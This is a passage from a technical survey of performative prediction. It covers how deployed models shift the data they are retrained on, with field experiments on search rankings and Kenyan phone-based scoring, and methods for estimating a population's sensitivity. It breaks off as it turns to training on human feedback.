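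Independent noise can also miss effects that pass from one person to another. When a navigation service changes its advice to a single driver, traffic hardly changes. As Kehrenberg and colleagues pointed out, a driver's travel time depends heavily on the recommendations that other drivers receive. The same could happen in lending if high interest rates across a town weakened the local economy. Suppose average losses are

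1 + 0.6 × (the borrower's own forecast) + 0.5 × (the average forecast in the town).

Noise that averages to zero leaves the second term unchanged, so the regression gives 0.6. But a new model that raises every forecast by 1 raises losses by 1.1, and retraining diverges. Data from more borrowers would make the 0.6 estimate more precise but would not correct it.

Wager and Xu (2019), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, studied this problem for a platform that pays suppliers, such as a ride-sharing company. Adding a small random amount to each driver's pay shows how drivers respond when the overall market stays the same. If the company raised everyone's pay, more drivers would work and each would get fewer rides, so the total response would be smaller. Wager and Xu calculated the total response by adding a market model in which drivers affect each other only through total capacity. Their method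 works if the model includes every important way drivers affect each other. *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (2020) instead slightly changes the policy for whole clusters of people, which captures effects within each cluster.

### The cost of random predictions

Noise makes published predictions less accurate, and if the operator wants to correct for feedback, there is a best amount to add. Suppose it subtracts the estimated feedback from each new prediction. If r is the root-mean-square size of the predictions, the formulas of Wager and colleagues put the expected squared error from noise and correction together at

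σ² + τ²r² / (nσ²).

The total error is smallest when σ² = τr/√n. With τ = 0.5, r = 1 and 100,000 cases, the best noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 and the total error is 0.0032. Ignoring a feedback slope of ρ gives an error of ρ²r², so the correction is worthwhile only if the slope is above about 0.056. With 1,000 cases, the slope has to be above about 0.18.

Chamandy and colleagues simulated this trade-off over 52 weeks, with 100,000 predictions a week and a feedback slope of 0.3. With noise of 0.1, the corrected predictions were at first about as bad as uncorrected ones, then improved quickly but erratically. Noise of 0.7 was about right. Noise of 1.3 made the early predictions poor, and the later ones were not stable enough to compensate. These amounts are much larger than 0.04, partly because the predictions in this simulation kept growing, which increased their natural variation.

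Accuracy can understate the harm when predictions influence outcomes. In the bank example with a = 0.6, noise of +0.25 raises a borrower's expected loss by 0.15. The forecast's error grows by only 0.1 because the forecast partly fulfils itself. The bank's accuracy figures would hardly show that the borrower is now more likely to default.

How much noise is acceptable depends on what people do with the prediction. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) suggests that a platform may be able to make very small changes to individual fees, but that larger price swings for everyone would cost customers too much. A small random change to a search result may make the page slightly worse. In a hospital, predictions of how ill patients are can affect their treatment and survival, so random noise could delay urgent care.

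Lending is also a poor setting for this method, because regulators would probably not allow the random interest rates that Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang warned of. Chamandy and colleagues proposed hiding the noise from other engineering teams so that those teams could not use the raw scores, but a lender that did the same would be hiding from applicants that their interest rates were partly random.

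## Field experiments that vary the deployed model

In a field experiment, some people get a different model or decision rule, and the experimenter compares their data with everyone else's. This is more direct than adding small random noise to single forecasts, which can miss much of what happens when a bank replaces the whole model. Researchers have run such experiments with search results and with a phone app in Kenya. The search studies measured performative power, which sounds similar to the sensitivity ε but can't replace it.

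### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, asked how far a firm can steer the people who use its service. Let z(u) be person u's data under the current model, and z_f(u) the data that the same person would produce if the firm deployed model f. With N people, performative power is

P = max over f of (1/N) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

the largest average change in people's data that any available model would cause. They proposed it for competition authorities, who often struggle to define the market in which a digital platform competes. The effect of any one available action gives a lower bound on P, and the investigator does not need to know the firm's prices, rivals or goals.

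P measures how much individuals' data change, whereas ε is based on changes in the overall distribution. Suppose one viewer watches ten hours of news a week and another watches two, and an update makes them exchange habits. Each viewer's data change by eight hours, so the firm has considerable power. But the distribution still consists of one person at ten hours and one at two, so its Wasserstein distance from the old one is zero. In general, moving each person's old data point to their new one is one way to turn the old distribution into the new one. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average movement that does this, so it is never more than the average individual change. A large lower bound on P therefore isn't evidence that ε is large. An upper bound on P is more useful, because Hardt and colleagues proved that no two permitted models produce distributions more than 2P apart.

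P also does not account for how different the models are. In an earlier example, the bank demands collateral once its forecast passes 2, which cuts average losses by 0.6. If the collateral cuts every borrower's loss by that amount and nothing else changes, P is 0.6 while ε is infinite. Even an exact value of P would therefore not show whether the convergence condition holds. A lower bound on ε requires knowing how much the distribution itself changes and how far apart the two models are.

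If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, a model fitted to data from any permitted deployment has a loss within 4LP of the best the firm could achieve, where P is the firm's power. When power is low, retraining could therefore swing back and forth forever without much harm to the firm's accuracy.

### The value of one ad slot

Hardt and colleagues obtained a value for P from a published study of search advertising. Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam compared ads whose ranking scores narrowly placed them in the first or second slot. Moving from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per impression, a 21% increase over the second slot's average of 0.0233.

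To bound the platform's power from the result for one ad, Hardt and colleagues considered all scoring rules that differ from the current one by at most δ, the largest gap between the top two scores for any viewer. At least one of these rules swaps the top two ads for everybody. If no viewer's clicks depend on what other viewers see, swapping the ads for everybody has the same average effect as swapping them for one viewer at a time. Under this assumption, P ≥ 0.0048.

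The click effect alone doesn't determine the slope, because the slope is that effect divided by the change in scores. A change of 0.1 would give 0.048 clicks per unit of score, and a change of 0.001 would give 4.8.

The swap can also reproduce the exchange of habits. Suppose half of the viewers see ad A above ad B and the other half see B above A. If the platform reverses both orders, A loses clicks in one half and gains the same number in the other. The distribution of the platform's training data stays the same if the data contain only ads and clicks, but it changes if the data also describe the viewers and the two halves differ.

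### Powermeter

A platform can run such experiments on itself, but outsiders usually can't. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran one from outside using Powermeter, a Chrome extension that rearranges search results before the user sees them. For each search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it picked an arrangement at random and applied it. The arrangement stayed the same if someone repeated a search or reloaded the page.

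The extension used six altered arrangements on Google. Three each swapped a pair of ordinary results (first and second, first and third, or second and third). One hid the box of shopping offers, one hid the box and the top ads, and one hid both and swapped the first two results. On Bing, the extension only swapped the first two results.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers excluded clicks from each person's first four days, when people might have been conscious of taking part, and clicks on pages that the extension could not read reliably. That left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

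| Swap | Result that moved down | Change in its click rate | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, first and second | First | −0.19 | 44% |
| Google, first and third | First | −0.27 | 63% |
| Google, second and third | Second | −0.06 | 39% |
| Bing, first and second | First | −0.26 | 53% |

The paper shows its confidence intervals only in charts, but the sample sizes allow a rough estimate. If the seven Google arrangements were equally common, each had about 6,400 clicks, and the 95% interval for the first row runs from about 0.17 to 0.21. It would be somewhat wider if the effect varied a lot between the 85 people. Bing had only about 500 clicks, and the same calculation gives an interval of 0.18 to 0.34, so the data do not establish that position matters more on Bing.

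Individual changes can cancel out in an average, so their average size is at least as large as the change in the average, which is 0.19. If Google could swap the first two results for everyone, its performative power over clicks on the first result is therefore at least 0.19, and at least 0.27 if it could also move that result down two places. The swap changes the distribution too. If each data point records only whether the searcher clicked the result that Google had ranked first, the share of clicks falls from 0.43 to 0.24, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.19. Estimating the sensitivity requires dividing this by the distance between the two ranking models, which is again unknown because the researchers never had access to the models.

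More importantly for retraining, the result in first place got the most clicks on average under every arrangement, even when Google had ranked it second or third. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues concluded that all these rankings are close to stable, as long as the engine does not personalise them. An engine that ranked results by raw click rates would therefore keep whichever order it started with. When the convergence theorem's condition holds, there is only one stable point, so the condition can't hold for an engine that retrains in this way. Google's own order did have some basis, because its first choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did there. A ranking method might recover that difference if it corrected for position, but not if it used raw click rates.

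The study was motivated by a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for demoting rival shopping services in its search results while displaying its own in a prominent box. On searches where the box normally appears, adding the box and ads and moving the first result down one place reduced that result's clicks by 66%. Such searches made up only 3.2% of the total, or roughly 1,500 clicks across all arrangements, so the 66% figure is much less certain than those in the table. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used it in a thought experiment about a rival that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, with 70% of those visitors arriving while the rival ranks in the top two. Allowing for a smaller effect in second place, they calculated that Google could redirect about 30% of the rival's traffic.

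The participants were people whom the researchers knew or had contacted, so other searchers may behave differently. The experiment also measures only the immediate response. Website owners rewrite their pages when a search engine changes its ranking for everyone, but they would not notice a change shown to only 85 people. Larger changes would have been risky. The Commission's investigation included an experiment on Bing that ended after a week because the results had become too poor for users.

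### Paying people to game a rule in Kenya

Many Kenyan lenders use an algorithm to decide on small loans from records of how applicants use their phones. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out one such lender's rule and took $30,000 in a day. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured how readily ordinary people change their phone use when a rule rewards it. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded calls, texts, app use and other behaviour. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so the app paid participants cash instead.

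Every week the researchers drew a new payment rule at random for each participant. Except in control weeks, the payment depended on one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. They drew the rate at random from six values, two of them negative, so some people lost money for each call or text. Participants had to accept the week's rule before they saw it, which kept them from accepting only the rules that paid well.

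The analysis assumes that changing a behaviour by Δ costs a person ½cΔ², where c differs between behaviours. Someone who earns w cents per action then gains most by adding w/c actions, so a behaviour with a lower c is easier to manipulate. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) listed the estimates in the study's online appendix. The last column is calculated from them by division.

| Behaviour | Cost c (US cents per squared action) | Extra actions a week at 1 cent each |
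|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| A call with someone not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Receiving a text on the week's busiest day for incoming texts | 3.47 | 0.3 |

The highest estimates exceed a billion, which in practice means that payments had no measurable effect on those behaviours.

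These numbers come closer to a measured sensitivity than anything from the search studies, because the experimenters knew the weights of every rule. If all people had the same costs, changing the weight on a behaviour by one cent would shift everyone's behaviour by 1/c. The sensitivity would be the largest of these shifts, about 29 texts for each cent. This estimate has two weaknesses as a safety check. The estimation method pulled responses towards zero to reduce noise, so the true sensitivity may be higher. The researchers also assumed that rewarding one behaviour had no effect on the others, because they could not estimate those effects precisely.

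Retraining can be stable even with a sensitivity of 29. If every participant sends 29 more texts, the difference in texts between high and low earners stays the same. A linear regression of income on texts then gives the same weight and a different intercept, and retraining settles almost at once. Retraining can become unstable when some people manipulate more than others. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, half of the people found manipulation ten times as easy as the other half. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people had responded to it. Retraining then alternated between a high and a low weight on the most easily manipulated behaviour, and was still doing so after 1,000 rounds. A rule that allowed for manipulation in advance had a squared error of about 7.

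The last part of the field experiment tested such an adjusted rule on real participants. The app offered them up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if their phone use led it to classify them as, say, high earners or intelligent. The researchers randomized whether the payment came from a standard rule or from one fitted to anticipate the responses they had estimated, and whether participants saw the formula. On average, the adjusted rules classified people more accurately. Revealing the formula reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% (95% interval about 11% to 35%) and that of the adjusted rules by 9.3% (about 1% to 18%). Using the estimated responses therefore improved decisions but did not eliminate the loss from disclosure.

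A real lender usually sees each applicant once, not every week. To mimic this, the appendix reports a repeat of the estimation with a single randomly chosen reward week per person. The estimated costs, averaged over many such draws, had a correlation of 0.9987 with the original ones. This shows that the method works without repeated observations. It is only weak evidence of how noisy the estimates from one round of applicants would be, because the average uses most of the original data.

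### When other people's models matter

All these experiments assume no interference, meaning that one person's outcome does not depend on the model that others receive. This assumption could fail for the Kenyan estimates if a lender used the rule nationwide. Receiving a call is harder than making one because somebody else has to place it. If all of a borrower's friends also needed incoming calls for their credit scores, they could call each other, and receiving calls might become much easier.

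Interference can make an estimate too high or too low. Let b be the effect of a borrower's own forecast on their average loss, and let c now be the effect of the average forecast in the town. In the earlier example, where high interest rates weaken a town's economy, adding noise to single forecasts revealed only b. A trial that raises the forecasts of a few borrowers by 1 also gives b, because those borrowers and their neighbours share the same town average. Raising everyone's forecast by 1 changes losses by b + c.

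| Town | b | c | Trial on a few borrowers | New model for everyone | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rates weaken the local economy | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Diverges |
| Borrowers are competing shops | 1.2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | Converges |

In the second town, when a shop fails because of its interest rate, its customers go to the other shops. Each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable point by 60%, but the trial wrongly suggests that retraining diverges. Kehrenberg and colleagues gave a similar example from schools. A warning label may get one student extra help, but with a fixed budget another student may then get less. A trial that labels a few more students could find a clear benefit for them even if labelling many more would not change the school's graduation rate.

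Other firms can cause the same error. Hardt and colleagues analysed a market in which people spread evenly over several identical firms. Suppose four lenders all train on the same credit records, and average losses are 1 + 1.2 × (the average of their four forecasts). If one lender alone raises its forecast by 1, average losses rise by 0.3, which suggests that retraining would converge. But if all four refit to the same records, their forecasts move together, so losses rise by 1.2 for each increase of 1 in the forecasts, and retraining diverges. A single lender could not discover this by experimenting on its own customers unless it knew how the others respond.

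### Randomizing by region or by period

A bank can include local spillovers by randomizing whole towns, so that everyone in a town gets the same model. In the example of the town with the weak economy, comparing treated with untreated towns gives the full response of 1.1. This estimate is less precise, because the number of towns now matters more than the number of loans. Suppose there are 100 towns with 100 loans each, losses vary between borrowers with a variance of 1, and average losses differ between towns with a standard deviation of 0.3 for unrelated reasons. If half of the towns get a forecast that is higher by 1, the standard error is about 0.063, compared with 0.02 when the bank randomizes borrowers within towns. The 95% interval around 1.1 runs from 0.98 to 1.22, so the bank can't quite rule out convergence. With 10,000 loans per town, the standard error would still be 0.060.

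Towns also trade with each other. If 40% of the spillover comes from neighbouring towns, whose models the bank draws independently, the comparison gives 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and retraining again looks safe. Larger regions would contain more of the spillover, but there would be fewer of them to compare. There may be no good enough boundary for a navigation service, because drivers cross all of them.

The alternative is to randomize periods, so that everyone gets the old model on some days and the new one on others. This captures spillovers between all users. Because the order is random, a recession or a holiday is as likely to fall in a period with the old model as in one with the new.

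Period randomization works badly when people respond slowly, because behaviour from one period carries over into the next. In the earlier example where 80% of the population stays as it was in each period, a bank that picks a model at random each period would measure a sensitivity of 0.22 instead of 1.1. It could keep each model for the eleven periods needed to see 90% of the response and compare only the last period of each block, but with weekly periods it would complete just four blocks a year. Randomizing by hour or day is reasonable for a navigation service, since Kehrenberg and colleagues expect traffic to settle within hours of a change in recommended routes, but it is nearly useless for a bank, whose borrowers may take years to respond.

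### Has anyone recorded a distribution map?

Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no distribution map recorded from real deployments. Powermeter is only a partial counterexample. It recorded real clicks under several arrangements, but each arrangement is a model's output for one search. Nobody knew which parameters would have produced it, so the clicks are not samples of D(θ) for any known θ.

The Kenyan experiment is a better one. An early version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), was already public when performative prediction was a new field. The researchers chose the weights of each rule, deployed it to real people who had money at stake, and recorded their behavior. They also varied one weight at a time, much as Li and colleagues later proposed for estimating how a refit depends on the deployed model. So the remark by Kehrenberg and colleagues is too strong if taken literally.

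Still, the data are sparse. They cover more than 60 behaviours with six payment rates each, so an even split of the 1,557 participants would put about four people at each combination in any one week. That is far too few to estimate a distribution without relying on the assumed cost formula. Most of the rules paid for a single behaviour and did not predict anything. The data show how features respond but not how outcomes do, because each rule lasted only a week and rewards for phone use could hardly change the incomes and test scores that the later rules predicted. The researchers also did not refit the standard rule to the manipulated data and deploy it again, which would have shown whether retraining settles as badly among real people as it did in their simulation.

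## Fitting a model of how the population responds

The Kenyan researchers assumed a cost formula and used it to predict the response to every payment rate from the responses to a few. A bank can do the same for the whole distribution map. It assumes a formula for D(θ) with some unknown numbers, estimates those numbers from a few deployments, and then calculates ε for all models, including ones it has never deployed.

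Researchers developed most of these methods to find the performative optimum, not to estimate sensitivity. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss on the data that results from deploying it. Retraining can converge to a much worse model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which every data point z equals εθ and the loss is −βθz + ½γθ². With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each refit multiplies the parameter by 0.75, so retraining converges to θ = 0. This is the worst possible model, because a deployed model's loss on its own data is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero. To avoid this, the bank has to know how the data would change under other models.

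### Location families

The simplest assumption is that a new model shifts every data point by the same amount, and that this shift is linear in the parameters:

z = z₀ + Mθ.

Here z₀ comes from a fixed base distribution and M is an unknown matrix. Statisticians call this a location family, and the lender simulation by Perdomo and colleagues is an example. Replacing θ with θ′ shifts the whole distribution by M(θ′ − θ), so the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is the length of that vector. The sensitivity ε is therefore the largest singular value of M, which is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector.

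To estimate M, Miller and colleagues deploy many models drawn at random from a normal distribution, observe a data point under each, and regress the data on the parameters. They also deploy θ = 0 repeatedly to sample z₀. They then simulate the data under any other model by adding the estimated shift to these samples, and choose the model that does best on its own simulated data.

Suppose the bank forecasts average losses on mortgages and on business loans, and each data point pairs one mortgage with one business loan. Each forecast affects both kinds of loan, because failing businesses lay off homeowners and struggling homeowners spend less.

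| Forecasts (mortgages, business) | Average losses (mortgages, business) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| 1, 0 | 1.6, 1.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1.5, 1.6 |

Subtracting the first row from the others gives the columns of M, which are (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.6). Raising both forecasts by 1 raises both average losses by 1.1, which is the largest singular value of M, so retraining under squared error diverges in that direction. The response to changing either forecast alone looks safe, because each column has a length of 0.78, which is below 1. The bank never deployed a model that raised both forecasts, so it knows about the combined response only by assuming that the effects add up.

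If losses have a variance of 1 and the bank observes one data point under each of 10,000 random models, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.01. A lender whose borrowers take years to respond cannot deploy 10,000 models. With the three deployments in the table, outside events no longer average out. If these events shift each deployment's average loss by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.17 no matter how many loans the bank observes, and the bank can't rule out convergence.

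For larger models, *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2024) proved that the error in M shrinks in proportion to √((d + m)/n) under regularity conditions, where d is the number of parameters, m the dimension of the data and n the number of observations. The error in ε is no larger. This rate is far better than the n^(−1/m) rate for estimating a Wasserstein distance without an assumed form. The largest singular value is still biased upward, because it picks out the direction in which chance errors add up most. With 100 parameters, 100 data dimensions and 10,000 observations, a population that ignores the model would appear to have a sensitivity of about 0.2 if the noise and the random models both have variance 1.

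The estimate of ε can also be biased downward if the bank has deployed too few models. Fitting a linear map with d parameters and an unknown base distribution requires d + 1 deployments that together vary the model in every direction. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) simulates a lender with nine features who has deployed only three models, which varied the weights on two features. The paper's estimate, a standard choice when data do not determine a matrix, assumes no response in untested directions and so gives the smallest ε that fits the data. In the simulation, this ε would be 0.5, although the other seven features could respond with a strength of up to 1.

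In a location-scale family, the model can also change the spread of the data linearly. Miller and colleagues gave the example of a normal distribution with a fixed mean and a standard deviation of sθ. Regressing the data on θ would show no response, although the true sensitivity is about 0.8s. The bank also has to regress the standard deviation on θ.

Miller and colleagues tested their method on the credit simulation. With a weak response, a few thousand samples were enough, while a search that did not use the linear form had not fully converged after a million. The simulated applicants followed the linear form exactly, so the test does not show how well the method works when real applicants deviate from that form.

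### Estimating the slope while updating

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) made weaker assumptions about the map in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*. They assumed that the data come from a known family of distributions, such as normal distributions with a fixed covariance, but let the mean f(θ) depend on the model in an unknown and possibly nonlinear way. Their algorithm, performative gradient descent, estimates how the average loss changes because the data shift with the model, and adds this estimate to the usual loss gradient, which ordinary retraining uses alone.

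The algorithm estimates the slope of f from past updates. It puts the recent changes in the parameters into one matrix, Δθ, and the corresponding changes in the estimated mean into another, Δf. The slope is then

Δf (Δθ)†,

where † denotes the pseudoinverse, which here amounts to a least-squares fit. With one parameter and one past update, this is just the change in the data divided by the change in the model. For normal data with a fixed covariance, the largest singular value of the result estimates the local sensitivity. The algorithm needs at least as many past updates as the model has parameters.

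Izzo and colleagues also bounded the error for one parameter. If each estimated mean is accurate to within δ and the slope of f changes by at most K per unit of θ, an update of length s gives an error of at most

2δ/s + Ks/2.

The first term comes from noise and the second from curvature. For δ = 0.01 and K = 0.5, the best update length is 0.28, and the error can still be as large as 0.14, so a bank that measured a slope of 0.9 could not conclude that the true slope is below 1. The bank also has to assume a value for K.

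In one simulation, a seller set prices between 0 and 5 for five goods whose average demand fell as prices rose. Full refitting treated demand as fixed and kept every price at 5, while performative gradient descent found the prices with the highest revenue. A follow-up paper, *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021), extended the method to populations that respond slowly. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, it also argued that ordinary people react to a few summary features of a model's behaviour and not to its exact parameters. If the bank knew which features those were, it could vary only those and would need far fewer deployments.

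### Statistical error and misspecification

Lin and Zrnic asked what happens when the assumed form is wrong. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Deploy randomly chosen models and record the data under each.
2. Choose a family of possible distribution maps, which they call a distribution atlas, and fit the member that best matches the data.
3. Calculate which model would have the lowest average loss if the fitted map were true, and deploy it.

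They compared this model's loss with that of the true performative optimum and proved that

excess loss ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The statistical error comes from having limited data. It is the largest difference, over all models, between the average loss under the fitted map and under the map from the same family that would be fitted with unlimited data. For many common families, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The misspecification error is the largest difference, over all models, between the average loss under that limiting map and under the true map, and more data cannot reduce it.

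Their example of a biased coin can be worked out by hand. Suppose a forecast θ between 0 and 1 changes the chance of heads to 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.3θ², but the forecaster assumes 0.5 + bθ. If the forecaster tries forecasts spread evenly from 0 to 1, the estimate of b converges to 0.325. The best forecast under the fitted map is then 0.96, which has an average squared error of 0.117. The true optimum is a forecast of 1, with an error of 0.100, so the wrong map still leads to a fairly good decision. It is a much worse measure of sensitivity, because the true slope rises to 0.7 at θ = 1, more than twice the estimate.

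The same difference appears in Lin and Zrnic's main experiment. They simulated data with five or ten dimensions that shifted by M₁θ plus a quadratic term of strength s, and fitted a map without the quadratic term. With s = 0, the excess loss fell towards zero within 50,000 samples. With larger s, it quickly levelled off at a positive value. Performative gradient descent and derivative-free search improved more slowly, and retraining by gradient steps soon stalled at a poor model. The experiment supports using an imperfect map to choose a model, but such a map may not give the right ε. Lin and Zrnic scaled M₁ so that its largest singular value was 1. If the trial models are symmetric around zero, the fitted matrix approaches M₁ for any s, so the estimated sensitivity approaches 1. The true sensitivity can be as high as 4 at s = 1.5, the largest value they tried.

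The error in ε can be arbitrarily large even when the misspecification error is small. Lin and Zrnic considered a population in which 95% of people behave as the fitted map predicts and the other 5% behave arbitrarily. The true and predicted distributions then differ by at most 5% in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event, and the excess loss from misspecification is correspondingly small. But if the 5% all change their behaviour at some cutoff, the true ε is infinite.

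An omitted variable can also make the estimate too low. If the bank leaves out one parameter that people respond to and varies the parameters independently, its estimates for the other parameters remain correct in large samples, so the bank could not detect the missing response from them.

Lin and Zrnic noted that their approach may be of limited use when the deployer knows little about how people respond. They suggested more flexible families, such as neural networks, for large datasets. A flexible family can follow a curved response more closely where the bank has data, but it allows a wider range of possible responses where the bank has none.

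### Learning what actions cost people

Economic theory can suggest a form that is less rigid than a straight line. *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model affects the data only through people's choice from a short list of actions. Its main example is Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury's labour market model, in which an employer hires everyone whose test score is above a threshold θ, and workers decide whether to acquire a skill that makes a high score more likely. The threshold can change how many workers have the skill, but not the distribution of scores among skilled workers or among unskilled ones. The setting is reverse causal because the skill that the employer wants to predict affects the score used to predict it.

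A worker acquires the skill if the expected gain in wages exceeds the cost, which differs between workers. Suppose the wage is 1 and, at a hiring threshold of θ, the chance of being hired is 1 − θ² for a skilled worker and (1 − θ)² for an unskilled one. The expected gain is then 2θ(1 − θ), which is 0.5 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.32 at a threshold of 0.8. If half of the workers acquire the skill at the first threshold and 32% at the second, then half have costs below 0.5 and 32% have costs below 0.32.

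Each threshold gives one point on the curve of the share of workers whose costs are below a given amount. Bracale and colleagues fit an increasing curve to these points by least squares, without assuming a formula for it, and give more weight to thresholds with more observations. An employer that can't see who is skilled can infer the share of skilled workers from the mix of scores if it already knows the score distributions of skilled and unskilled workers.

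This form makes testable predictions about new thresholds. A threshold of 0.2 also gives a gain of 0.32, so 32% of workers should acquire the skill at that threshold too. If the share is very different, the assumed gain is wrong. Bracale and colleagues proved that, with suitable random costs, this form can reproduce any response in which the share of people who choose an action rises with its relative benefit, even if those people are not acting strategically.

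For two actions, the largest error in the curve, away from its ends, shrinks in proportion to

(log n / n)^(α/(2α + 1)),

where α describes how smooth the true curve is. For α close to 1, halving the error takes about eight times as much data. In simulations of the labour market, the estimated curve came close to the true one even when the employer saw only scores. Bracale and colleagues also proposed trying more thresholds where the share is near one half, since random variation is greatest there. All their simulated workers followed the assumed decision rule.

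An accurate cost curve may still not give a useful estimate of ε, because ε depends on the curve's slope. The least-squares fit is a staircase, whose slope is zero on each step and infinite between steps. Bracale and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve, which has a sensible slope but requires the additional assumption that the true curve is smooth. Their theorem for α below 1 allows true curves that are infinitely steep at some points, for which ε would be infinite.

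### Preparing for an error in the fitted map

Xue and Sun accept that the fitted map is probably wrong and choose a model that does reasonably well under every similar map. They measure similarity by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two probability densities. For a chosen radius ρ, they consider all maps whose distribution is within ρ of the fitted one at every θ, and deploy the model whose worst average loss over these maps is lowest. If the true map lies within the radius, the model's real loss is no higher than this worst case.

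In the first credit experiment, the fitted map had a sensitivity of 0.5, while the true value varied around it. The robust model's loss varied less across these values than the ordinary optimum's. The robust model's worst-case advantage was greatest when the true value could be far from 0.5. In the experiment with three deployments, the ordinary optimum was better when the fitted map was correct.

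The difficulty is choosing ρ. Xue and Sun suggested selecting it to cover a prescribed set of maps, or testing several values on a small amount of data from the real population. The first method requires the bank to list the maps it considers possible, and the second gives evidence only about models the bank deploys.

The method limits the loss but does not bound ε. For normal data with variance 1, a radius of 0.02 allows the true mean to be as much as 0.2 above the fitted mean for one model and 0.2 below it for a nearly identical one, so the response can be arbitrarily steep. A collateral rule that cuts average losses by 0.4 at some cutoff would fit within this radius and could still stop retraining from converging.

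### Methods that take ε as an input

Bandit algorithms search for a good option by trying some and using the results to decide what to try next. The algorithm by Jagadeesan and colleagues needs only an upper limit on ε, not a formula for the distribution map.

If the limit is too low, the algorithm can rule out the best model. Suppose the loss changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the data, and the bank's current model has an average loss of 0.5. Another model, at a distance of 1, has a loss of 0.8 on the current data. If the bank believes that ε is 0.2, deploying the other model could reduce its loss to 0.6 at best, so the bank discards that model. If ε is really 0.6, the model's loss could be as low as 0.2. The bank never deploys the model, so it can't discover the mistake from that model's data.

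Jagadeesan and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total extra loss compared with deploying the best model every time. According to Bracale and colleagues, their bound for T deployments is proportional to

T^((d+1)/(d+2)) · ε^(d/(d+2)) + √T,

where d is at most the number of parameters. The average extra loss per deployment then goes to zero. With an underestimated ε, the theorem no longer applies, and if the algorithm discards the best model, the average extra loss may never go to zero. An overestimate is much less harmful. For d = 10, doubling ε raises the first term by 78%, because the bank tries more models than necessary. A bank that relies on such an algorithm should therefore use the upper end of its interval for ε, and not the best estimate.

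Some later methods do not take ε as an input. The algorithms in *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) are one example, but their performance guarantees still assume a finite ε, so a bank that does not know ε cannot calculate how good its guarantee is. Chen, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Bandit Feedback*, search for the best data distribution and then for a model that produces it. The method's regret grows polynomially with the number of parameters instead of exponentially, but this requires assuming that the average loss is a convex function of the distribution's parameters.

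### Fitting a line to a response that levels off or jumps

Suppose the bank assumes a linear response and observes 10,000 loans under each of four forecasts. Losses have a variance of 1 around their average. In the first two rows of the table, the bank tries forecasts of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and in the last row it tries 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.

| True average loss | Fitted slope | 95% interval | True ε | Retraining from zero |
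|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 0.36θ | 0.36 | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.36 | Converges |
| 1 + 1.2θ up to θ = 1, then 2.2 | 0.36 | 0.35 to 0.37 | 1.2 | Converges |
| 2.2 up to θ = 2, then 1.6 | −0.36 | −0.37 to −0.35 | Infinite | Alternates between 2.2 and 1.6 |

The intervals are equally narrow in all three cases, but only the first interval describes the true sensitivity. They account for chance variation in losses but not for the possibility that the response isn't linear. In the second case the bank is lucky, because retraining soon reaches the flat part of the curve. In the third, the fitted line implies that retraining settles at 1.93, but it never settles.

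With four deployments, the bank could notice that the line fits badly. Its average losses are accurate to about 0.01, and the line misses some of them by 0.12 in the third case and by up to 0.48 in the second. Two deployments would not reveal the bad fit, because a line can always be fitted perfectly to two points.

A better fit is not enough either. In the third case, the bank could replace the line with three line segments that pass through all four averages. The steepest segment, between 1.5 and 2.5, has a slope of −0.6, so the convergence condition still appears to hold. The segments fit the data as well as the true response does, but they imply that retraining settles at 1.94.

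The bank can test that prediction by deploying a forecast of 1.94. Average losses are then 2.2, so the fall of 0.6 must happen between 1.94 and 2.5. The slope between those two deployments is about −1.07, with a 95% interval from −1.12 to −1.02, and the convergence condition does not hold.

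## What the distribution map is in training on human feedback

A bank can learn how borrowers respond only from data about them. A company that trains a language model on human feedback has an advantage, because part of the process connecting its model to its data is its own training code, which it can rerun at will. The rest of the process depends on people, and there the company faces the same difficulties as the bank.

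### Where the loop is

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy is the language model that writes a response y to a prompt x. The standard process, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, has four stages:

1. The company fine-tunes a pretrained model on example responses, which gives a reference policy.
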